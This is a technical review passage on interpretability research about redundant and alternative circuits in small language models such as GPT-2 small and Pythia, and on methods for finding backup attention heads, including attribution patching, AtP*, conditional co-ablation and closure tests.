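Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for alternative circuits on purpose. Their main model is GPT-2 small, which they treat as a graph of about 32,500 connections. A learned mask selects a few connections that can do the task while all the others carry zero. They then repeat the search with a penalty for reusing connections from earlier circuits:

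$$\text{loss} = \text{task error} + a \cdot \text{size} + b \cdot \text{success without the circuit} + c \cdot \text{reuse}$$

The search looks for the circuit with the lowest loss, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ set how much each term counts. The first term favours circuits that give the right answer, the second favours small circuits, the third favours circuits whose removal breaks the model, and the last is the new penalty. The search found two accurate circuits for each of nine tasks, including these four. Overlap is the number of shared connections (or components) divided by the number that appear in either circuit.

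| Task | Accuracy of the two circuits | Overlap in connections | Overlap in components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 100%, 100% | 4.1% | 64.2% |
| Grammar tests (BLiMP) | 96.8%, 92.6% | 5.1% | 66.9% |
| "Himself" or "herself" | 96.0%, 95.3% | 6.2% | 62.1% |
| Python documentation | 98.9%, 100% | 11.0% | 93.0% |

The two Mary-and-John circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 connections and share 96 of them. The paper describes this overlap as close to chance, but two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46. The overlap also depends a good deal on the penalty. Without it, two runs with different seeds overlapped by 18.5%.

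Each of these circuits uses around 70% of the model's components, and they share most of them. They differ mainly in which connections between components they keep, so the result is weak evidence that different sets of heads can do the task.

Across 20 circuits for the Mary-and-John task, 7,382 connections appear in at least one circuit, but only 11 appear in all of them. Those 11 connections do the task with over 90% accuracy on their own, which suggests that they are a common core. The overlap is also larger than chance would produce, because each circuit contains only about 3% of the connections, and 20 random circuits of that size would almost certainly have none in common. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* instead treats the small overlap as evidence against a common core.

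Three of the connections are enough for 86.7%. They run from the token embeddings to the first MLP, from there to the value input of L10H7, and from L10H7 to the output. This is surprising, because L10H7 is a negative name mover, which normally attends to "Mary" and lowers its score. In the three-connection circuit, however, its query and key inputs are zero, so it presumably attends equally to every token. It would then lower the score of "John" about twice as much as that of "Mary", because "John" occurs twice. If so, the circuit gets the right answer by a shortcut that the intact model doesn't use.

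The larger circuits may depend on the same shortcut. Removing these three connections lowers the circuits' average accuracy to 52.3%, about the level of guessing. When the researchers prohibited the three connections from the start, the search found no circuit above 80% accuracy. It did find accurate circuits without them when each circuit had to handle only one order of the names, but such a circuit can succeed by always choosing the first name, or always the second, without detecting the repetition.

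In the intact model, removing any one of the three connections leaves accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowers it to about 31%. This resembles the three-head example, in which any two heads are enough. But these connections form a chain, which a single cut already breaks, so it is unclear why a second cut does so much more damage.

On Pythia-160M, the same search again found circuits with few connections in common. Their average accuracy on the Mary-and-John task was only about 80%.

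### Does the theorem prove redundancy?

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* also presents a theorem about the existence of faithful circuits with low overlap. In plain words, it assumes that:

- components add their outputs to the residual stream, with no layer norm;
- the effect of a set of connections on the logits is roughly the sum of their separate effects;
- the model prefers its answer by a wide enough margin that the changes from pruning can't reverse it;
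- two sets of connections exist that overlap little and have nearly the same total effect on the logits.

The last assumption is the redundancy itself. The theorem therefore presupposes redundancy and shows that, given the other assumptions, both sets are faithful circuits.

The proof tries to establish that such a pair exists by counting. It considers all circuits with $s$ of the model's $E$ connections. Each circuit changes $D$ numbers, namely the relevant logits on every test prompt, and the proof rounds these changes to a grid with spacing $\delta$. If there are more circuits than grid cells, at least two circuits must fall into the same cell and have nearly the same effect. To guarantee that two such circuits also overlap little, the proof requires

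$$\binom{E}{s} > (1 + V)\left(\left\lceil \frac{2sB}{\delta} \right\rceil + 1\right)^{D}$$

where $B$ is the largest effect that one connection can have and $V$ limits how many circuits overlap heavily with a given one.

This condition is hard to meet. The proof counts one connection for each head and each MLP, which gives GPT-2 small 156 connections and fewer than $2^{156}$ possible circuits. The right-hand side is at least $2^D$, so the condition fails once $D$ reaches 156, which takes only 78 sentences if we use the logits of two names per sentence. Matching circuits may still exist, but the counting argument no longer guarantees them. Also, two circuits in the same cell match each other, but both could differ from the full model in the same way. The theorem rules this out by assuming that pruned circuits stay close to the full model.

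The experiments, then, carry the paper's case.

### Different circuits that do the same thing

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) also found many circuits for one task, but they argue that the circuits carry out the same computation. They tested five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, rather than GPT-2. The task was the kind of copying that induction heads perform. The model reads five words followed by a target word, then ten unrelated words, then the same five words again, and has to predict the target.

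Makou and colleagues kept the rule the same but drew the words from one of four frequency bands, from rarer to very common. A fifth condition mixed the bands. They ran a greedy search three times per condition in each model, which produced 75 circuits.

| Pythia model | Overlap, same condition | Overlap, different conditions | Accuracy on own condition | Accuracy on other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
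| 70M | 79.5% | 76.3% | 42% | 39% |
| 160M | 58.9% | 55.7% | 92% | 90% |
| 410M | 44.6% | 43.0% | 96% | 95% |
| 1B | 47.8% | 46.5% | 93% | 90% |
| 1.4B | 38.5% | 36.6% | 88% | 86% |

A circuit found with one kind of word, such as rare or common words, works almost as well on the others. Circuits found with the same kind of word still overlap slightly more than circuits found with different kinds, so the model can appear to have specialised connections for each kind. Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialization, because the circuits differ in structure without a matching difference in tests of what they do.

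They also counted how many of the five conditions each connection appeared in. In all models above 70M parameters, the connections found in at least three conditions were enough to recover nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. Connections found in only one condition recovered none of it on their own, and just 1 to 2% of them appeared in all three runs. Most of these unstable connections involve attention heads, but the heads that perform induction are mostly in the core that all conditions share.

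One of the paper's headline figures is that adding a condition's "specific" connections to this core helped the other conditions 81 to 97% as much as its own. This figure needs some care because the gains equal the entire difference between the core and the full circuit. The added connections therefore probably include many that several conditions share, which would help more than one condition. The accuracies in the table don't have this problem.

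The circuits are not fully interchangeable either. In the 1.4B model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common ones, while circuits from the common bands scored 71.7% on the rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to the rare-word circuits being larger. In a second task, subject–verb agreement, circuits again transferred well, and the rare-word circuits were not consistently larger.

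To check whether the tests could have missed a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorised answer after another. In six of these models, separate ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79% and circuits for different rules by 21%, and the parts specific to one rule did not help with the other.

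The tests can distinguish copying from recall, but not one copying mechanism from two duplicates, because both duplicates would work on rare and common words alike. Makou and colleagues acknowledge that most of their results fit either possibility, and that deciding between them would require targeted ablations of several circuits.

### Circuits look different at different scales

How much circuits vary depends partly on the units researchers use to describe them. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared circuits made of whole heads and MLP blocks with circuits made of single MLP neurons. They used six tasks and five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, but not GPT-2.

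To measure consistency, they scored every unit on each of 1,000 prompts and kept the top 10% as that prompt's circuit. The task's circuit consists of the units that appear for at least half of the prompts. Reuse is the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they zero-ablated whole circuits:

$$\text{specificity gap} = \text{drop from ablating the task's own circuit} - \text{mean drop from ablating other tasks' circuits}$$

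A gap near zero means that a task depends about as much on another task's circuit as on its own. The two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP, both estimate every unit's effect at once.

| Measure | Scoring method | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse | RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap | EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap | RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

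Whole components recur across a task's prompts, but they mostly recur across tasks too, so their high reuse is poor evidence that a task has its own stable circuit. Neurons are much more specific to a task, but few of them recur across its prompts. The reuse of components is also weak evidence about attention heads in particular. In the two Gemma models, over 90% of the EAP-IG circuits consisted of MLP blocks, and in one Llama model, 14 of the 17 components common to all six tasks were MLP blocks.

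The scoring method can affect which components end up in a circuit more than the task does. For the same task, EAP-IG and RelP circuits of whole components overlapped by only 23%, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56%. A researcher comparing circuits from different papers could easily mistake a difference in method for a difference in mechanism.

### Three explanations for the many circuits

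*All Circuits Lead to Rome* concludes that a model has many valid mechanisms for one task, all active in normal use. Makou and colleagues conclude that searches return different samples of one mechanism because the searches describe it in more detail than the behaviour determines. Alternatively, the test may be too weak and accept circuits that reach the right answer in ways the intact model doesn't.

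If two circuits were independent mechanisms, the model should still perform the task with either one removed but fail with both removed, as with the capped pair of heads. The GPT-2 results don't show this. Removing the first Mary-and-John circuit leaves 93% of the second one's connections in place, but accuracy falls to 46.2%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the search favoured circuits whose removal breaks the model, and removing the first circuit also removed the 96 connections the two share. A better test would remove only the connections unique to each circuit, first separately and then together, using a less disruptive method than zero ablation.

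If the circuits are samples of one mechanism, repeated searches should keep finding a core of components that produces most of the behaviour. Repeated searches did find such a core in the Pythia models. GPT-2 small also has one, though L10H7's role in it suggests a shortcut.

If the test is too weak, a stricter one should make the circuits more alike. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* makes this comparison with another learned-mask method. When the Mary-and-John circuits only had to favour the right name, the lowest overlap between any two was 6.4%. When they had to match the model's probabilities for all words, the lowest overlap rose to 34%, and accuracy stayed above 96%. Larger circuits overlap more by chance, but these were still far too small for chance to explain the increase.

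Results from other models also suggest that more alternative circuits can pass an easier test. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested every subset of 12 selected neurons in three small models to see which could change the answer to a two-step question. For example, a model asked for the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower had to answer "France" instead of "Paris". In 15 of the cases that all 12 neurons together could flip, the right answer led by less than 4 logits, and two separate subsets could each flip the answer in 13 of them. This was true of only 4 of the 13 cases with a larger lead. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs confirmation.

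For the Mary-and-John task, a weak test probably explains much of the variety among circuits. The backup heads are better evidence of real redundancy, because removing them together with the name movers hurts performance far more than removing either group alone.

Sentences that mislead the intact model would be a more direct check. GPT-2 small usually still chooses the right name when an added sentence makes both names occur twice. A circuit that only penalises the more frequent name should be wrong about half the time on these sentences.

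## How can redundant heads be found?

GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so testing every possible group of them would take $2^{144}$ ablations, or about $2 \times 10^{43}$. Testing every small group is feasible. Gong and colleagues needed 2.9 seconds on one GPU to ablate each head once on 48 prompts, or about 0.02 seconds per ablation. At that speed, testing all 10,296 pairs would take three and a half minutes, and testing all 487,344 groups of three would take under three hours. But there are eleven heads in the group made up of the three name movers and their eight backups, and testing every group of that size would take about six million years. Researchers therefore use shortcuts, each of which can miss some kinds of redundancy.

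### Removing a group and searching again

Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers with only two searches, one before and one after removing the name movers. This works when the researcher already knows a group of heads that do one job. But the second search also finds heads that mattered just as much before the removal.

Greedy search doesn't need a known group. It removes the head whose removal does the most damage, then repeats this with the heads that are left. Building a group of eleven this way takes 1,529 ablations. The search is weakest at the start. Suppose that A and B are a capped pair and that C adds 0.2 to the output independently. Removing A or B alone does no damage, so the search removes C first. A and B are then tied with any head that does nothing, so the search can pick one of them only by chance. If it picks A, it will find B at the next step. Wang and colleagues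 drew ten heads at random at each step, which makes a pick like A more likely because the most damaging heads are often not among the ten.

*AtP* (Kramár et al., 2024) tests a method that patches many random groups of components. Each component's score is the average damage from groups that contain it minus the average damage from groups that don't. If every head has a probability $p$ of being in a group, either head of a capped pair gets an expected score of $p$, because removing A does damage only when B is also in the group. The paper treats this interaction as a source of bias because it aims to estimate the effects of single components, but the interaction is useful for finding redundancy. A small $p$ makes the interaction hard to detect, and a large $p$ removes so many heads that the model may stop working.

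### What gradients miss

Gradients are much cheaper than repeated ablation. Attribution patching estimates what would happen if a head's clean output $h$ were replaced with its corrupted output $\tilde{h}$:

$$\text{estimated effect} = (\tilde{h} - h) \cdot \frac{\partial Y}{\partial h}$$

The gradient measures how much the model's output $Y$ changes when one head changes slightly and everything else is held fixed. Both heads of a capped pair therefore get an estimate of zero.

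Gradients can also make redundant heads look too important. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained small transformers, with four layers of four heads, to reverse or sort lists of numbers, then compared the size of each component's weight gradients with the accuracy lost by ablating that component. The two measures ranked components fairly similarly for reversal (rank correlation 0.72) but agreed poorly for sorting (0.27). In one of the ten sorting models, the correlation was −0.18.

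In the sorting models, many heads in layer 1 had large gradients, but ablating any one of them alone did little damage. Ablating one of these overrated components lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while ablating them together lowered it by 43.8 points. The joint drop is 14 times the average drop from one component, and Ye concludes that it is 14 times the drop expected from the individual results. However, the expected drop should be the sum of the individual drops, not their average. The models had about 3.5 overrated heads each, so if Ye ablated all of them, the sum would be about 11 points, and the joint drop would be about four times that.

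That still suggests redundancy, though not in every model. In one, the joint loss was 14 points and the average single loss was 9. Even two losses of that size add up to 18, so the joint loss was smaller than the sum of the separate losses, whereas redundancy would make it larger. Ye argues that the gradients are high because every active component receives one, whether or not another could replace it. Ye didn't test this on GPT-2.

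### Correcting the gradients

Kramár and colleagues correct two errors in attribution patching and call the improved method AtP*. One error comes from the softmax. When a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, a tiny change in its query barely changes the attention weights, even if replacing the whole query would change them substantially. AtP* recomputes the attention weights with the replaced query or key and uses gradients only for the rest of the model.

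The other error arises when later layers compensate. Suppose a head directly raises the logit difference by 1.00 and a later layer lowers it by 0.90 in response, so the head's total effect is 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the later layer's response by 10%, the estimated total effect is only 0.01, and the head looks irrelevant.

To prevent this, AtP* uses a technique called GradDrop. It repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's $L$ layers, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output, and combines the estimates:

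$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{L-1} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left| \text{estimate with layer } \ell \text{ blocked} \right|$$

In a 12-layer model, blocking the layer that responds gives an estimate of 1.00. Blocking the head's own layer gives 0, and blocking any one of the other ten layers gives 0.01. The score is therefore $(1.00 + 10 \times 0.01)/11 = 0.10$, ten times the uncorrected estimate.

Kramár and colleagues tested AtP* on Pythia models. For attention components in the largest model, most of the improvement came from recomputing the softmax. GradDrop found a few important MLP neurons that would otherwise have been missed, but it helped less when they averaged over many prompts. Even with perfect estimates, AtP* would miss a capped pair, because it estimates the effect of patching one component at a time and patching either head alone has no effect.

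Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, instead try to estimate the effect of several changes at once. They start with redundancy inside a single head. Suppose that a head divides its attention between two positions that carry the same information. Lowering the attention score of one position shifts attention to the other, so the head's output stays the same. The gradient for the score $a_j$ of position $j$ shows why this position looks unimportant:

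$$\frac{\partial Y}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \ne j} s_k (g_j - g_k)$$

Here $s_j$ is the attention weight on position $j$, and $g_j$ is how much the output rises per unit of attention there. If the two main positions have the same $g$, their difference is zero, and the only terms left involve positions that get hardly any attention.

The correction raises the softmax's temperature during the backward pass, which makes the softmax flatter. For example, if the attention weights are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and $g$ is 1, 1 and 0, the gradient for the first position is $0.49 \times 0.02 \approx 0.010$. At a temperature of 2, the weights become about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09, and the gradient rises to about 0.042, ignoring a constant factor. The full method also holds the layer norms fixed. When a component feeds both inputs of a multiplication, such as a query and a key, the method halves the gradient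 because ordinary backpropagation would count the component twice.

Edin and colleagues tested the method on a benchmark that includes the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small. The benchmark scores circuits of many sizes by how much of the model's performance they recover. Their method scored 2.24, compared with 1.20 for ordinary attribution patching and 2.30 for patching each connection in turn, which is far slower. A score above 1 means the circuits favour the right name more strongly than the full model does, presumably because they leave out heads that oppose it. A high score therefore does not show that a circuit is complete.

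The temperature change also seems to matter least of the three corrections. In a related test on Llama-3.2 1B, Edin and colleagues ranked the tokens of a question-answering prompt by importance and scored how much the prediction depended on the top-ranked ones. Leaving out the temperature change lowered the score from 0.69 to 0.68, while leaving out the layer-norm correction lowered it to 0.36. The temperature change also addresses competition between positions for one head's attention, not redundancy between heads.

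### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues go back to removing a known group and searching again, but they subtract what each head was already doing. They call the method conditional co-ablation. The researcher supplies a primary set $S$, such as the three name movers, and then follows these steps:

1. Run the intact model and save its logits.
2. Ablate each of the other heads alone and measure how far the logits move.
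3. Ablate the whole primary set and save the new logits.
4. With the primary set still removed, ablate each of the other heads again and measure how far the logits move from those in step 3.
5. Subtract each head's result in step 2 from its result in step 4, and rank the heads by the difference.

If $z_M$ stands for the logits after ablating the heads in $M$, the score of head $u$ is

$$\text{growth}(u \mid S) = \mathcal{E}(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}) - \mathcal{E}(z_\emptyset - z_{\{u\}})$$

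The function $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change $v$ in the logits, averaged over prompts:

$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \text{average of } \sum_i p_i (v_i - \bar{v})^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the intact model's probability for token $i$, $v_i$ is the change in its logit, and $\bar{v}$ is the average change weighted by probability. $\mathcal{E}$ is therefore a variance. Shifting all the logits equally doesn't affect it, since the probabilities stay the same. The researcher also doesn't have to specify the right answer. With three name movers removed and 141 heads to rank, the method takes 283 ablations.

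As a small example, take a model that chooses only between "Mary" and "John" and gives each a probability of 0.5. Ablating a head that adds $d$ to the logit of "Mary" then gives $\mathcal{E} = 0.25\,d^2$. These heads are made up:

| Head | Adds to "Mary", intact | Adds to "Mary", primary set removed | $\mathcal{E}$, intact | $\mathcal{E}$, removed | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant backup | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | +1.00 |
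| Partly active backup | 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 1.00 | +0.75 |
| Steady contributor | 3 | 3 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0 |
| Idle head | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Head that changes sides | −1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Fading suppressor | −2 | −0.4 | 1.00 | 0.04 | −0.96 |

Ranking heads by ablation effect in either state alone would put the steady contributor first, while ranking them by how much that effect grows puts the two backups first. But growth compares the effect's size and ignores its direction, so a head that switches from opposing "Mary" to supporting it scores no higher than an idle head. L11H2 and L10H7 both switch when the name movers are removed, so the method could rank them too low.

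In the toy model that Gong and colleagues use to prove that a fully dormant backup can look irrelevant in the intact model, the output is

$$q + (1 - q)\,b$$

where $q$ is 1 while the primary set is present and 0 once it is gone, and $b$ is the backup's activation, which is always 1 unless the backup is ablated. While $q$ is 1, the output is 1 whatever the value of $b$, so the backup has the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as an irrelevant head whose activation is also 1. Once $q$ is 0, the output equals $b$, and ablating the backup lowers it from 1 to 0.

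The proof covers only those three measurements. A researcher could still tell the two heads apart in the intact model by looking at something else, such as which tokens they attend to.

### How well it finds the known backups

Gong and colleagues checked whether the method ranks the eight documented backups above the other 133 heads in GPT-2 small. They compared it with several other scores, using the ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup outranks a randomly chosen other head:

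| Score | State of the model | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation effect | Intact | 0.603 |
| GradDrop | Intact | 0.665 |
| Ablation effect | Name movers removed | 0.758 |
| Similarity of activity to the name movers | Intact | 0.93 |
| Change in GradDrop score | Both | 0.938 |
| Conditional co-ablation | Both | 0.941 |
| Attention to the right name | Intact | 0.96 |
| Change in direct contribution to the answer | Both | 0.971 |
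| Ratio of the two ablation effects | Both | 0.984 |

The paper's main comparison is between 0.941 and 0.665, the best result for a standard attribution score in the intact model. Most of the gain comes from comparing the two states, since GradDrop does almost as well when used the same way. Three simpler scores do better than conditional co-ablation, though the ratio's advantage over the difference is not statistically significant. The other two require the researcher to know the right answer. The change in direct contribution also has a built-in advantage, because Wang and colleagues used direct effects after the knockout to pick the backups.

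The ranking has a high AUC (0.941), but few heads are backups, so a researcher who follows it will still come across many heads that are not. Only four of the eight documented backups are in the top eight, and six are in the top 20. Some of the apparent mistakes may be real backups, since the original list depended on an arbitrary cut-off.

To avoid relying on that list, Gong and colleagues made another list without removing any heads. It contains five heads that attend to the right name and tend to copy names but contribute little in the intact model. Conditional co-ablation found these heads with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablation.

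The ranking depends on which heads are in the primary set. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random groups of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, the damage from removing them, and how far removal moved the logits. With these groups as the primary set, the AUC averaged about 0.40, slightly worse than chance. Freezing the layer norms raised the AUC for the real name movers to 0.983, so rescaling doesn't explain the result either.

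### Does it complete the circuit?

Gong and colleagues also added the eight top-ranked heads to a circuit without backups. They measured incompleteness as the difference between how much the full model and the circuit lose when the name movers are removed:

| Circuit | Incompleteness |
|---|---|
| Without backups | 0.47 |
| With eight random heads | 0.50 |
| With the documented backups | 0.30 |
| With the top eight by conditional co-ablation | 0.24 |
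| With the top eight by ablation effect after the removal | 0.18 |

The simplest score in this comparison completes the circuit best, even though only one of the eight heads it picks is a documented backup. Gong and colleagues argue that it picks heads with large effects in general, rather than heads from the missing branch. To test this, they removed each set of eight heads along with the name movers and compared the resulting logit difference with the one after removing the documented backups. The average discrepancy was 1.71 for the simple score, 0.99 for conditional co-ablation and 1.24 for random heads. Because conditional co-ablation did only somewhat better than random heads, this is modest evidence that it picks out the right branch.

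### Other jobs and other models

Gong and colleagues tested the method on other jobs by using four groups of heads in GPT-2 small as primary sets, with three forms of prompt for each. They checked whether heads with high growth also contributed more to the repair, which they measured by freezing each head on different prompts. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.123. It averaged 0.204 for name movers, 0.193 for induction heads, 0.066 for S-inhibition heads and 0.030 for duplicate-token heads. The method therefore predicts repair only slightly better than chance, and hardly at all for the last two groups.

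They also tried it on eight models outside the GPT-2 family, including Pythia, Gemma and Llama models. In each, they removed the four strongest induction heads and the ten heads with the highest growth, then measured how much worse the model became at continuing a repeated sequence. In all eight, removing these heads did 1.9 to 22.5 times as much damage as removing the same four induction heads and ten random heads.

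Other scores did about as well. Averaged over model families, the factor was 6.70 for conditional co-ablation, 6.86 for GradDrop and 6.59 for ordinary attribution patching. In three of the eight models, removing the ten next-strongest induction heads did more damage. The test also can't separate backups from other useful heads, since removing any head that helps with repeated sequences adds to the damage, whether or not that head compensates for another.

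### Choosing the primary set

Conditional co-ablation needs a primary set of heads to start from, and Gong and colleagues leave the choice to the researcher. The set doesn't have to be complete. With only one of the three name movers in it, the AUC was still 0.94. Adding unrelated heads does more harm, and four of them lowered the AUC to 0.74.

The primary set is hardest to choose when redundancy hides the main heads. Ablating one head at a time reveals neither head of a capped pair, so the researcher has no reason to include either. Denoising would find both, which is another reason to combine it with noising. In a model as small as GPT-2 small, a researcher could also use each head in turn as the primary set, which amounts to testing every pair. But that would miss heads such as L11H2, which respond only to a larger loss.

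### Testing clusters of heads

Another approach is to look for heads that tend to be active together and then ablate them as a group. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, did this in three models with about a billion active parameters each, though not in GPT-2. For each text, Xu recorded the largest attention weight each head gave to any token, and marked the head as "on" if that weight was above the head's median. Xu then used a statistical model to estimate which heads tended to be on together, and a clustering algorithm to group them. Existing labels for the heads' roles helped Xu choose one cluster to test.

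Heads can be active together without working together, for example because they respond to the same earlier signal. Xu therefore ran what the paper calls a closure test, which sets the outputs of all the heads in the cluster to zero and compares the effect on predictions with that of zeroing five random groups of the same size. A cluster passes if zeroing its heads makes predictions worse, and clearly worse than zeroing the random groups does.

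| Model | Text | Heads in cluster | Change in loss, cluster ablated | Change in loss, random heads ablated | Xu's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Artificial repetition | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 | Pass |
| Pythia 1B | Artificial repetition | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 | Weak pass |
| OLMo 1B | Natural | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 | Pass |
| Pythia 1B | Natural | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 | Pass |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | Natural | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 | Fail |

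The five-head cluster in OLMo is the clearest success. All five heads are in the first layer, and ablating them does slightly more damage than ablating all 16 heads in that layer.

The cluster in OLMoE failed even though the statistics behind it looked sound. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLPs. Clustering on all the natural texts found almost nothing. When Xu sorted the texts by which MLPs they used, one group gave a much clearer result, 3.05 standard deviations above what random groupings gave. But ablating the resulting cluster lowered the loss on those texts, meaning the model predicted better without these heads, and lowered it even more on the other texts (−1.25).

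In Pythia, ablating the nine heads on natural text lowered the correct token's logit by 3.00 but raised the loss by only 0.05. Xu takes this as a sign of redundancy, with later layers making up for the missing heads. But the loss depends on how the correct token's logit compares with the others, so the other logits must have fallen by about as much. A simpler explanation is that the ablation lowered all the logits together, which doesn't affect the probabilities and requires no compensation. The nine heads do seem to matter, since accuracy fell from 27.9% to 21.1%, but the difference between the changes in logit and loss is poor evidence that other heads compensated.

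Closure tests can also reject heads that share a job. The three name movers in GPT-2 small might well fail one, because other heads compensate for most of the effect of ablating them. A cluster that passes may also contain no redundancy, since each head could supply a separate part of the result. To test whether the heads can replace one another, a researcher would also have to ablate each head alone and compare the sum of those losses with the loss from ablating the whole cluster.
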